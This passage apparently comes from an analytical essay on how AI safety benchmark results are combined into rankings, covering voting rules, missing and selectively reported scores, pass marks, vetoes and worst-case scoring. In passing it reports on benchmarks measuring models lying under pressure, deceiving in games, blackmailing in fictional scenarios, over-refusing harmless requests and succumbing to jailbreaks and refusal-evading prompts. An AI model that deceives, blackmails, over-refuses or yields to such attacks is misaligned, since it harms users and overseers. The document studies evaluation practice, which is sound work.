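Before applying a voting rule, evaluators also need to decide whether a high score on each test is good or bad. A high score on a virology test counts as a merit in a capability ranking, because it shows useful knowledge, but as a hazard in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general point in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5 may be judged worse than its GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot.

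Suppose D knows more virology than R and is better at coding, but refuses fewer requests for help with biological weapons. The direction of the virology test decides which model wins:

| Test | Winner if virology knowledge is a merit | Winner if it is a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Virology knowledge | D | R |
| Coding | D | D |
| Refusal of biological misuse | R | R |
| Result | D, 2–1 | R, 2–1 |

Someone who copies all three scores from a capability table and counts higher numbers as better is voting for the more dangerous model. Counting lower virology scores as better helps in this case, but it would also penalize a knowledgeable model with excellent safeguards. The danger comes from a model both having the knowledge and sharing it freely, and adding up separate votes doesn't capture that combination.

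A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, and the version that Wang and colleagues used gives the same credit for refusing as for trying and failing. Of the 18 models they compared on three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. It also came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, labelling only 4 percent of them correctly.

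Refusal has a similar problem with direction, since some tests reward refusing and others reward answering. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and it ranks models in largely the opposite order to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If a suite contains one test of each kind, their votes will often cancel out, and the other tests will determine the ranking. If it contains only tests that reward refusing, a model can gain votes by refusing almost everything. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that measures with similar names may reward refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, or declining to answer when uncertain.

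### Safety tests that follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and the computing power used in training. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they reported that this was true of about half the benchmarks they examined. They used "safetywashing" to describe the risk that a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

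Later work found a less uniform pattern. Desai and colleagues confirmed that some safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than with one another. But on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse. Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.44 between a model's knowledge and its tendency to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

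How closely a safety test tracks general knowledge can depend on which score an evaluator takes from it. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

A safety result that correlates with capability can still be correct, since a model that follows instructions better may really be safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely on long tasks, but that capability alone did not make them reliably safe.

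Under a voting rule, a safety test that closely follows capability may add another vote for the most capable model. Suppose a suite has two capability tests, two safety tests that closely follow capability, and one critical test of biological misuse. Three of the five tests are labelled as safety tests, but if D is the most capable model, it can win the first four and fail the misuse test, as in the original five-test example.

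## Published safety rankings and the gaps in what is reported

Most published safety rankings average their test results, so a model's good results on some tests can make up for a failure on another. Of the rankings described here, only TSArena relies on pairwise votes, and its voters are people instead of tests. None uses a tournament solution such as the top cycle.

### Averages, grades and votes

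The Center for AI Safety gives the six tests in its Risk Index equal weight. If a model's virology score worsens by 60 points, its index score therefore worsens by only ten. The Center reports capability scores on two separate leaderboards, so high capability scores can't offset poor safety results. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability leaderboards but ninth on the Risk Index.

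HELM Safety also uses a plain mean, taken over five benchmarks. Kaiyom and colleagues ran all five on every model because developers' own reports covered so few of these benchmarks. They cite a survey which found that, as of March 2024, evaluators of leading models had used only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018.

A safety ranking with no missing scores can still leave out a harder version of a test. Kaiyom and colleagues reran HarmBench on nine models with prompts that a program had altered to get past refusals. Scores fell by an average of 26 percent, and the order of the models changed. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4o mini by 0.898 to 0.849 on the ordinary prompts but lost by 0.602 to 0.765 on the altered ones.

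Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, rank models on safety and capability together. They wanted to reward balance, so they measure how far a model is from a perfect score on both. If x is the safety score and y the capability score, each between 0 and 1, the combined score is

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2).

Suppose model D scores 0.50 for safety and 0.90 for capability, while model R scores 0.70 for both. Their averages are equal, but the formula penalizes imbalance, giving D 0.64 and R 0.70. The penalty is limited, though. If D had perfect capability and the same safety score, it would get 0.65 and rank above a model that scored 0.64 for both.

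The safety score summarizes many tests, which the team draws from a pool of 57 datasets. If all 57 counted equally, failing one completely would lower a model's score by less than two points out of 100. The top model in the first release, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did well on most tasks but struggled on a test of resistance to prompt extraction. The team uses a different sample of the datasets each quarter, so the current round may not include a test that a model fails.

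The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averages them within each area and across areas. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

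Counting the areas each company wins would change part of this order. xAI has a better letter grade than the Chinese developer Z.ai on risk assessment and safety frameworks, a worse one on current harms, and the same one in the other three areas, so xAI would win 2–1. But on current harms Z.ai has a C− and xAI an F, and Z.ai's average across all areas is higher, at 0.88 against 0.65.

Safety benchmarks have little influence on these grades. They supply four of the nine indicators for current harms, one of the six areas. Reviewers choose their own weights within each area, but if they counted the nine indicators equally, benchmarks would make up about 7 percent of a company's overall grade. Meta came fourth even though its newest model, Muse Spark, had no score on any of the four benchmark indicators. Buyers also can't use a company's grade to choose between that company's models.

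TSArena shows visitors two unnamed models' answers to the same adversarial prompt and asks which model handled it better. It has collected 500 votes across 12 categories, including child safety and financial fraud, or about 42 per category. Even six models would form 15 pairs, with fewer than three votes per pair in each category on average. Visitors may also prefer a refusal that sounds confident to one that is more thoughtful.

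LMArena, the much larger site for general preferences, fits the Bradley–Terry formula to its visitors' votes. According to its *FAQ*, the site extends the formula to control for the style of an answer. That could reduce the advantage of a confident tone, but it wouldn't help visitors spot dangerous answers.

### The price of defeating a safeguard

FAR.AI avoids combining unlike scores by ranking models only on monetary cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical, biological or cyber threats.

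| Model | Overall result | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated cost above $14,000 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated cost above $14,000 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 | Not given |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $24 (cyber) |

The overall figure for Grok 4.5 is the cost of an attack that worked in every domain. An attacker interested only in cyber would pay less than half as much. The cost in the weakest domain is therefore more useful for judging risk, because strong protection against chemical misuse does not stop a cyberattack. The announcement gives the weakest-domain cost for only one of the two models that broke.

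The costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The result for the two strongest models covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and the group doesn't treat it as proof that the models are secure.

An average can hide this kind of weakness. In May 2026, Grok 4.3, an earlier version, ranked third of eight models on the Risk Index with a mean score of 47.1. It scored 90.1 on Agent Red Teaming, the index's test of resistance to attack, on a scale where 100 is worst.

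### Four methods on real scores

The Future of Life Institute reprints the Risk Index scores test by test, so readers can compare the average with other rules. The table below shows five of the eight models. Lower scores are safer on every test.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 75.8 | 68.0 |
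| Refusing hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Overconfidence on exam questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 58.5 | 50.3 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 15.8 | 53.8 |
| Deception in games (Machiavelli) | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 56.6 | 55.7 |
| Harm in adventure games (TextQuests) | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 22.0 | 18.8 |

Opus and GPT-5.5 tie, with each doing better on three tests, and both beat the other three models. Grok beats Gemini 5–1 and GLM 4–2, and Gemini beats GLM 4–2. There is no cycle. Because of the tie, there is also no Condorcet winner, and the top cycle consists of Opus and GPT-5.5.

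Now suppose GPT-5.5 and Grok are each missing their worst result, which is 84.0 on virology for GPT-5.5 and 90.1 on Agent Red Teaming for Grok. The next table shows the outcome before and after removing these scores, with each method using only the scores that remain.

| Method | All scores | Two scores missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Opus 34.8, GPT-5.5 42.3, Grok 47.1, GLM 54.5, Gemini 57.7 | GPT-5.5 33.9, Opus 34.8, Grok 38.5, GLM 54.5, Gemini 57.7 |
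| Pairwise majority | Opus and GPT-5.5 tied, then Grok, Gemini, GLM | GPT-5.5, Opus, Grok, Gemini, GLM |
| Top cycle | Opus and GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Worst test | Opus 56.0, GPT-5.5 84.0, Grok 90.1, GLM 98.4, Gemini 99.5 | GPT-5.5 52.0, Grok 53.7, Opus 56.0, GLM 98.4, Gemini 99.5 |

When no scores are missing, the four methods nearly agree. Opus is first or tied for first under each of them, and the only reversal is between GLM and Gemini. When two scores are missing, all four methods put GPT-5.5 first, and the first missing score alone would have been enough to cause this.

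Ranking by worst test changes the most. It is the strictest method when the table is full, but it uses only one score per model, and a developer can remove that score by not publishing it. Opus falls from first to third even though its own results have not changed.

The mean changes partly because it no longer compares the models on the same tests. Opus's 34.8 includes a virology score of 42.3, which is worse than its average on the other five tests. On those five, Opus still does better than GPT-5.5, averaging 33.3 against 33.9. Averaging only the available scores therefore penalises Opus for having a virology score.

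Pairwise majority compares two models only on the tests they share. Without virology, GPT-5.5 beats Opus 3–2, but the full scores show a 3–3 tie. The stricter count from the section on missing comparisons would leave the result open until GPT-5.5 had won four of the six tests.

The two blanks were chosen to change the ranking. Only 26 of the 435 ways to remove two of the 30 scores, or 6 percent, change which model has the best mean. The pairwise majority result is easier to change in this table because the top two models are tied. Removing any one of their 12 scores breaks the tie, in favour of Opus in six cases and GPT-5.5 in the other six.

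The Risk Index has no pass marks. If virology were the only critical test and a model had to score 50 or less to pass, Opus and Grok would pass, while GPT-5.5, GLM and Gemini would fail. GPT-5.5 still ranks above Grok under every method, even when no scores are missing. It also shares first place under pairwise majority, where its three-point lead over Opus on Agent Red Teaming cancels a deficit of nearly 42 points on virology.

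The pass mark is invented, so this is not evidence that GPT-5.5 was too dangerous to release. The choice of critical tests also affects which models pass. If Agent Red Teaming were also critical, with the same pass mark, Grok would fail and only Opus would pass both tests. GPT-5.5 would still be in the top cycle.

### Gaps in the published averages

Real rankings already contain gaps like these. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max has no Agent Red Teaming score, so its published Risk Index of 56.3 is the average of only the other five tests. This places it fifth of eight, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the missing score, its six-test average could be from 46.9 to 63.6, placing it between third and seventh. An Agent Red Teaming score above 64.5 would put it behind Gemini, and five of the seven models that took that test scored above 64.5.

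In the HELM Safety scores from the same report, Gemini has 0.00 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias where higher is better. Guessing among three answers should score about a third, so the zero may reflect answers in the wrong format rather than extreme bias. Gemini's published average is 0.87, which matches the mean of its other four scores. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh. It would hardly affect pairwise majority, since Grok 4.3 beats Gemini 4–1 if BBQ counts and 3–1 if it doesn't.

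A ranking can also leave out a whole test. Qwen has the highest HELM Safety average of the eight models, 0.98, and on the rounded scores it beats all the others head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But HELM Safety has no test like the Risk Index's virology test, on which Qwen scored 99.5, almost the worst possible result.

Adding virology to the five HELM Safety tests would change the pairwise majority results only slightly. Qwen would still beat Opus, by 3–2 instead of 3–1, but its 2–1 win over GPT-5.5 would become a 2–2 tie. Qwen and GPT-5.5 have the same score on the other two tests, one of which is SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests that Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists as saturated. The mean scores would change more. With the virology score reversed so that higher is safer, Qwen's average would fall to 0.82, behind Opus at 0.90 and GPT-5.5 at 0.84.

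Qwen comes first in a well-known safety ranking that leaves out the test it does worst on, virology refusal. If that test were critical, Qwen would count as dangerous under almost any pass mark. This failure doesn't depend on an unusual voting rule or a voting cycle.

### How much is missing

The full public record is much emptier than these tables. Before filtering, the table behind *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks in May 2026, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6 percent) had scores. If the scores were spread at random instead of being concentrated on popular models, two models would share about two benchmarks on average.

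Dropping the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores reduces the gaps but does not remove them. When the researchers kept only models with at least 20 scores and benchmarks with at least 12, they had 41 models and 69 benchmarks left, and more than half of the scores were still missing.

A model's documentation often doesn't fill the gaps. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models) on the hosting site Hugging Face. More than 90 percent described the model's architecture and how well it performed. Only about 65 percent discussed safety evaluation, often superficially.

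Mamirov and colleagues also scored the public documentation of 50 models, giving each model up to four points per topic for reporting on deception, hallucinations and child safety. The models lost 148 of the 200 available points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Three language models assigned the scores by majority vote, using web search results, and the searches may have missed some documents. The scores measure what developers disclose, so a model with thorough documentation could still be dangerous.

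Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist.

### Who reported the score

A reported result is more useful if a second party has checked it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, or 1.4 percent of the possible pairs. For 98.2 percent of the covered pairs, only one party reported a result.

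Different organisations often report different scores on the same measure. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where such scores could be compared, and in 94 of them (52 percent) the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but it gives reason for caution when comparing models by pairwise majority. If different organisations tested models A and B, a two-point lead may reflect who ran the test.

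Readers usually can't check whether the test conditions matched. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. For the 180 pairs with reports from both developers and independent evaluators, developers supplied none of these settings and evaluators supplied 16.6 percent on average.

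Independent testing seems to be more common for safety than for other subjects. Developers were the only source for 0.8 percent of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 percent on agent benchmarks and 12.5 percent on general ones.

However, Reuel and colleagues drew heavily on public leaderboards and standard testing software, which would seldom include a developer's private test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. The low figure therefore doesn't show that outsiders have checked the most critical results. It may also mean that developers rarely publish scores on the public safety benchmarks.

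Conflicts between sources can also affect a ranking. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* preferred release announcements to independent leaderboards when it found more than one score for the same cell. The paper acknowledges that developers' figures may be too favourable. Such a bias would matter less for its aim, which was to predict scores roughly, than for a safety ranking.

### Whether developers choose the gaps

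Gaps in reporting distort rankings most when developers withhold their worst results. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in capability scores. They divided benchmarks from 2024 onwards into nine that at least one leading developer had reported and ten that none had, and estimated each model's capability from each group separately. If developers favour benchmarks that make their models look good, the estimates from the first group should be higher.

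They were 0.12 units higher, on a scale where the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. To test whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. The p-values, the shares of random divisions that gave at least as large a gap, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37. The study therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers trained for particular benchmarks or reported results selectively.

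This finding offers limited reassurance. With only 19 benchmarks, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it. If four developers published their biology scores and a fifth withheld a bad one, the benchmark would still count as reported, and the comparison was not designed to detect the missing score. None of the benchmarks measured whether models refuse dangerous requests.

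*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) provides direct evidence of selective disclosure on preference leaderboards. It found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Reporting only the best of many results inflates a score even if the models are all equally good. If 27 equally good versions had independent, normally distributed errors in their ratings, the highest rating would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. The public table would omit the other 26 results, so readers would see a complete row with a misleading score and no sign that anything was missing.

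The two findings are compatible because they concern different choices. Ho and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks, while Singh and colleagues examined which versions of a model appeared on one leaderboard. Neither study shows how often developers withhold failed safety tests. Developers have a stronger motive to hide a failed safety test than a mediocre mathematics score, but that alone doesn't show that they have hidden any.

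The closest evidence on safety comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey of the nine companies in its index. The five that answered all received higher overall grades than the four that did not. The lowest grade among those that answered was Z.ai's 0.88, just above Alibaba's 0.87, the highest among those that did not.

Companies with weaker safety practices may be less willing to answer questions about them. But not answering could itself have lowered a company's grade, because the index counts survey participation as one of its indicators and the answers gave reviewers more evidence to credit. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. To do so, an outsider would have to run the safety tests that developers left unpublished and compare the results with the published ones.

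## Minimum standards, vetoes and worst-case scores

The simplest way to stop good results from hiding a bad one is to remove failing models before ranking. An evaluator chooses the critical tests and sets a pass mark for each. The evaluator then removes any model that scores below a pass mark or has not taken every critical test, and ranks the rest by whatever rule suits the purpose.

In the made-up table from the first section, model X scored 60 on a biology test with a pass mark of 95, but still beat both rivals. A minimum standard disqualifies X, and Y then beats Z 2–1. Withholding the biology score no longer helps X, because a missing score also disqualifies it.

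### Why an excluded model cannot come back

The check compares a model's own scores with fixed numbers, so the other models can't affect its result. Adding or removing another model could put the dangerous model D first under the Borda count, but it can't help D pass the biology test.

A cycle cannot bring D back either, because the top cycle, the uncovered set and every other tournament solution choose only from the models still on the list. Those models may form a cycle, and gaps on the other tests can change which of them wins, but every possible winner has passed every critical test. D can return only if it gets a new score on the critical test, or if the evaluator lowers the pass mark or drops the test.

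The evaluator has to remove the failing models before ranking the others. In the five-test example, every Condorcet-consistent rule selects D alone, so removing D after the vote leaves no winner, even though its rival R passes and would win if D were removed first. Failing models can also distort a Borda count if they are included in it. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, model 2 ranks first alone only because model 4 is included. If model 4 fails a critical test and is removed before the count, models 1 and 2 tie.

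Treating a blank as "not passed" can exclude a model even when other evidence favors it. Suppose biological misuse were the critical test in the first section's table of real results, with a pass mark of 90. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon would pass. Claude Opus 5.5 would drop off the list because it has no score in that column, although it refused about 99 percent of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER. An evaluator should record such a model as "not shown to pass" instead of calling it dangerous. Only the critical tests have to be complete, because blanks on the other tests don't exclude a model.

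### Giving one test priority

An evaluator can also protect a critical test by ranking the models on that test first and using the others only to break ties. If the evaluator consults the other tests in a fixed order, this works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

The method meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. It produces a ranking for any set of scores. If every test ranks A above B, the first test does too, so A finishes above B. The order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two. But the first test decides every comparison in which it doesn't tie, so it is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

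Dictatorship is a serious fault in an election, where it lets one citizen overrule all the others. It is much less of a fault when the dictator is a test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents, because good coding scores arguably should not make up for a bad result on that test.

A dictator test has too much influence on how safe models are ranked, though, because even a tiny lead on it outweighs the results of every other test. Only one test can be the dictator. If biology comes first and cyberattacks second, the model that does best on the biology test ranks first even if it completely fails the cyberattack test. Minimum standards can apply to any number of tests, and each test can exclude a model.

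An evaluator could soften the priority rule by grading the biology test only as pass or fail and using the other tests to rank the models within each grade. This looks almost the same as a minimum standard, but it differs when every model fails. The models then all tie on biology, and a dangerous model wins on the other tests.

The two-grade ballot can't prevent this because it gives the same ranking, with all models tied, whether they all pass or all fail. A minimum standard can distinguish these cases because it uses absolute scores, which Arrow's theorem leaves out. It also leaves excluded models unranked, whereas Arrow's theorem requires a ranking of every model.

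The theorem still applies to the models that remain, if there are at least three and the evaluator uses only their ranks. Some rules will produce cycles, and others will reverse the order of two models when a third is added. Those faults are much easier to accept when every model has met the standard.

### Vetoes in an older field

The problem of one bad result among many good ones is older than AI testing. Multi-criteria decision analysis is the study of how to choose between options that differ on several criteria, such as possible sites for an airport. In the 1960s the French mathematician Bernard Roy developed a method called ELECTRE, which later grew into a family of methods. It compares options in pairs, and many versions include a veto. Option A "outranks" option B if it meets two conditions:

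- **Concordance:** the criteria on which A is at least as good as B carry enough of the total weight.
- **No veto:** on no criterion j does B lead A by more than a veto threshold vⱼ. In symbols, gⱼ(B) − gⱼ(A) ≤ vⱼ for every j, where g is the score.

Suppose again that D scores 0.99 on four tests and 0.40 on biology, while R scores 0.86 on all five. The tests have equal weights, a model must do at least as well as another on tests carrying 70 percent of the weight to outrank it, and the veto threshold for biology is 0.30. D scores higher on tests carrying 80 percent of the weight, but R's lead of 0.46 on biology exceeds the veto threshold, so D doesn't outrank R. R scores higher only on biology, which carries 20 percent of the weight, so it doesn't outrank D either.

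The two models are then incomparable. The original ELECTRE method draws up a shortlist in which no option outranks another, and every option left out is outranked by at least one on the list. With only these two models to choose from, both D and R are on the shortlist, so the veto stops D from outranking R but does not eliminate D.

ELECTRE's veto also depends on the rival's score. If D scored 0.60 on biology, it would fail a pass mark of 0.80 but still outrank R, because its 0.26 deficit would be too small to trigger the veto. A rival that scored 0.95 on biology would trigger the veto against D. A later version, ELECTRE Tri, comes much closer to a minimum standard because it compares each option with fixed profiles instead of with other options.

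In *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries* (2009), Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo apply Condorcet's approach to composite indicators, which combine many statistics to rank countries. For each pair of countries, they add up the weights of the indicators that favour each one. They then choose the full ranking with the most total support.

For AI models, take D, R and a third model M, which comes last on four tests and between R and D on biology. With equal weights, D has 80 percent support against R and against M, and R has 100 percent against M. The ranking D, R, M therefore has total support of 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.6. The ranking R, D, M has 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.0, and no other order reaches 2.6, so D comes first.

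Munda and Nardo nevertheless call their method non-compensatory, meaning that it has no exchange rate between indicators. In a weighted average, a large enough gain in income can cancel a rise in pollution, and the weights determine how large the gain has to be. Their method ignores the size of a gain, so a weight expresses only how important an indicator is. Several indicators together can still outvote another, and the definition gives no indicator a veto. The method is therefore compensatory in the sense used in the earlier sections, because four wins make up for one failure.

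### Gates in recent evaluation frameworks

Some AI researchers use "non-compensatory" in the stronger sense. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. A model might correctly recognise that a chemical reactor is losing its cooling, but recommend an action that relies on a faulty sensor or that the model has no authority to order.

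Each proposed action has to pass five gates. The record must be complete, the evidence valid, the hazard understood, the action permitted and the predicted physical result acceptable. If an action fails any gate, the software records its overall score as "None" instead of zero, which keeps it out of the ranking. Actions that pass all five get a weighted average that includes their usefulness.

Leaving out failed actions can inflate the average score of the model that proposed them. Suppose a model proposes ten actions, of which nine score 0.90 and one fails a gate. Its average is 0.81 if the failure counts as zero. If the failure is left out, the average rises to 0.90, and the model ranks above a rival with ten acceptable actions that each score 0.85.

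Misra and colleagues recommend reporting how many actions failed each gate, which would expose the problem. They limit their claim to individual actions in two simulated plants and don't treat a pass as evidence that the model is safe. Someone choosing between models would need another gate, such as a rule excluding any model if more than a set share of its actions fail.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) combines grades with a veto. It grades a system from 0 ("Unacceptable") to 4 ("Excellent") in eight areas, including safety, fairness and efficiency. If 20 percent or more of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety grade is 0, however well it does on the other safety tests, and the framework flags it as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions.

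It matters where the veto is applied. An agent that gets 0 for safety and 4 in the other seven areas averages 28/8 = 3.5, halfway between "Good" and "Excellent". Raza and colleagues therefore report the eight grades separately and offer no default weights for combining them. Anyone who averaged the grades and dropped the warning would hide the safety failure.

Their threshold is also lenient. On the framework's scale for rates where lower is better, 19 percent earns a 2, "Adequate", so an agent that takes nearly one unsafe action in five would not be vetoed. The thresholds are defaults that later versions may change, and Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in real deployments.

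They treat a missing result more leniently than the simple rule at the start of this section does. If no test in an area suits a type of system, they mark the area "not applicable" so that nobody mistakes the gap for a failure. They also void a benchmark's score if contamination, meaning test material that has leaked into training, reaches 40 percent, and they then mark whatever the benchmark was meant to measure "not applicable". This is fair for a coding test, but for a critical test it would let a developer replace a failure with a blank. A blank on a critical test has to keep the model off the list until the evaluator finds a clean test.

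Alongside its ranking of jailbreak costs, FAR.AI published a minimal standard that requires models to withstand a defined set of attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the group built the standard entirely from defences that developers already use. A model that fails is therefore open to attacks that other developers have learned to stop, though passing does not certify that a model is secure.

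Basing the minimum standard on current practice makes it hard to dismiss as unrealistic. But such a standard can't require a defence that no developer has yet deployed, even if the hazard warrants one.

### Taking the worst result

Another approach keeps every model in the ranking but scores it by its worst results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, let users switch between average and worst-case scores. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, covering four risks from the EU's code of practice for AI developers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

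The team presented each item in several versions. It reworded the request, changed its tone or framing, asked the model to reconsider its answer, or placed the request in a simulated workplace with documents and an earlier conversation. Higher scores are safer. The average score uses all versions, while the worst-case score takes only the model's lowest result on each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
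|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 | 73.22 |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.31 | 61.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 16.22 |

Llama 3.1 8B is slightly ahead of Gemma 4 31B on average but more than 14 points behind it in the worst case. Only five of the 153 pairs among the 18 models change order between the average and the worst case.

The choice of score matters much more for a pass mark than for the ranking. With a pass mark of 60 points, 16 of the 18 models would pass on their average scores but only seven on their worst-case scores. An evaluator who cares only about the ranking could use either score, but one who sets a minimum standard has to specify which.

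"Worst case" here refers to how each request is presented, and the final score still averages over items. A model that gave dangerous answers on a tenth of the items and perfect ones on the rest would score 90, even if that tenth included every question about nerve agents. To guard against a critical hazard, an evaluator would also need a separate pass mark for the items that test for it.

Worst-case scores also depend on how many versions of each item the testers try. If a model handles each version safely 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it handles every version of an item safely 77 percent of the time when there are five versions and 60 percent when there are ten. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the testers tried the same versions.

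When an item's score is the minimum across its versions, a single faulty version can also determine that score, whereas an average would dilute the error. In a blind check by Emmerson and colleagues, a human rater judged that 83 percent of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm. For manipulation, the share was 67 percent.

### Per-risk decisions in the EU Code and company frameworks

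Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

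Developers that follow the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the estimates with criteria fixed in advance. The chapter lets them proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin.

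This is a form of minimum standard because each risk must be acceptable on its own. A low risk of cyberattacks can't make up for an unacceptable risk of biological misuse. If any risk is unacceptable, the developer has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

The chapter also allows some comparisons between models. For instance, a developer can skip its regular six-monthly report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. This must be true for every identified risk, not just a majority of them.

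The chapter leaves the developer to set and justify the tiers. Many developers had already published their own safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under its benchmark, when a model reaches a set capability level, its safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the company should pause.

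Such a pair can deal with the combination of hazardous knowledge and weak safeguards, which separate votes could not capture. It requires stronger safeguards for models with more hazardous knowledge, but sets no limit on the knowledge itself.

Anthropic made a decision with a similar structure in November 2026, when it chose to open Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but restrict Claude Mythos 5.2, the version without the same safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also reports that a leading developer delayed a launch until it could deploy stronger biological and cyber safeguards. A developer can make either decision without comparing its model with a rival's.

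The written commitments were much looser than the benchmark. Overall scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which undoes the main advantage of a minimum standard. If a company may release a model whenever a rival already sells an equally risky one, the rival's release can make an excluded model eligible. The earlier argument that adding a model cannot do this holds only if the pass marks are fixed.

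### Where to set the pass mark

Experts can reasonably disagree about pass marks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. Small changes to a pass mark can also change which models pass. In the previous section's Risk Index example, only Claude Opus 4.7 passed both critical tests with a limit of 50, and no model would pass with a limit of 40.

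But averages also have thresholds, even if nobody chose them. In the D and R example, the plain average puts D first as long as D's biology score is above 0.34. If D scored 1.00 instead of 0.99 on the other four tests, that threshold would fall to 0.30. A published pass mark is easier to criticise because people can see it, and it stays the same when D gets better at coding.

Random error is a more practical problem. Suppose the pass mark is a refusal rate of 80 percent and a test has 100 independent prompts. A model with a true refusal rate of 79 percent would pass nearly half the time. The evaluator could require at least 87 refusals, which a model with a true rate of 80 percent would reach less than 5 percent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 85 percent would then fail about two times in three.

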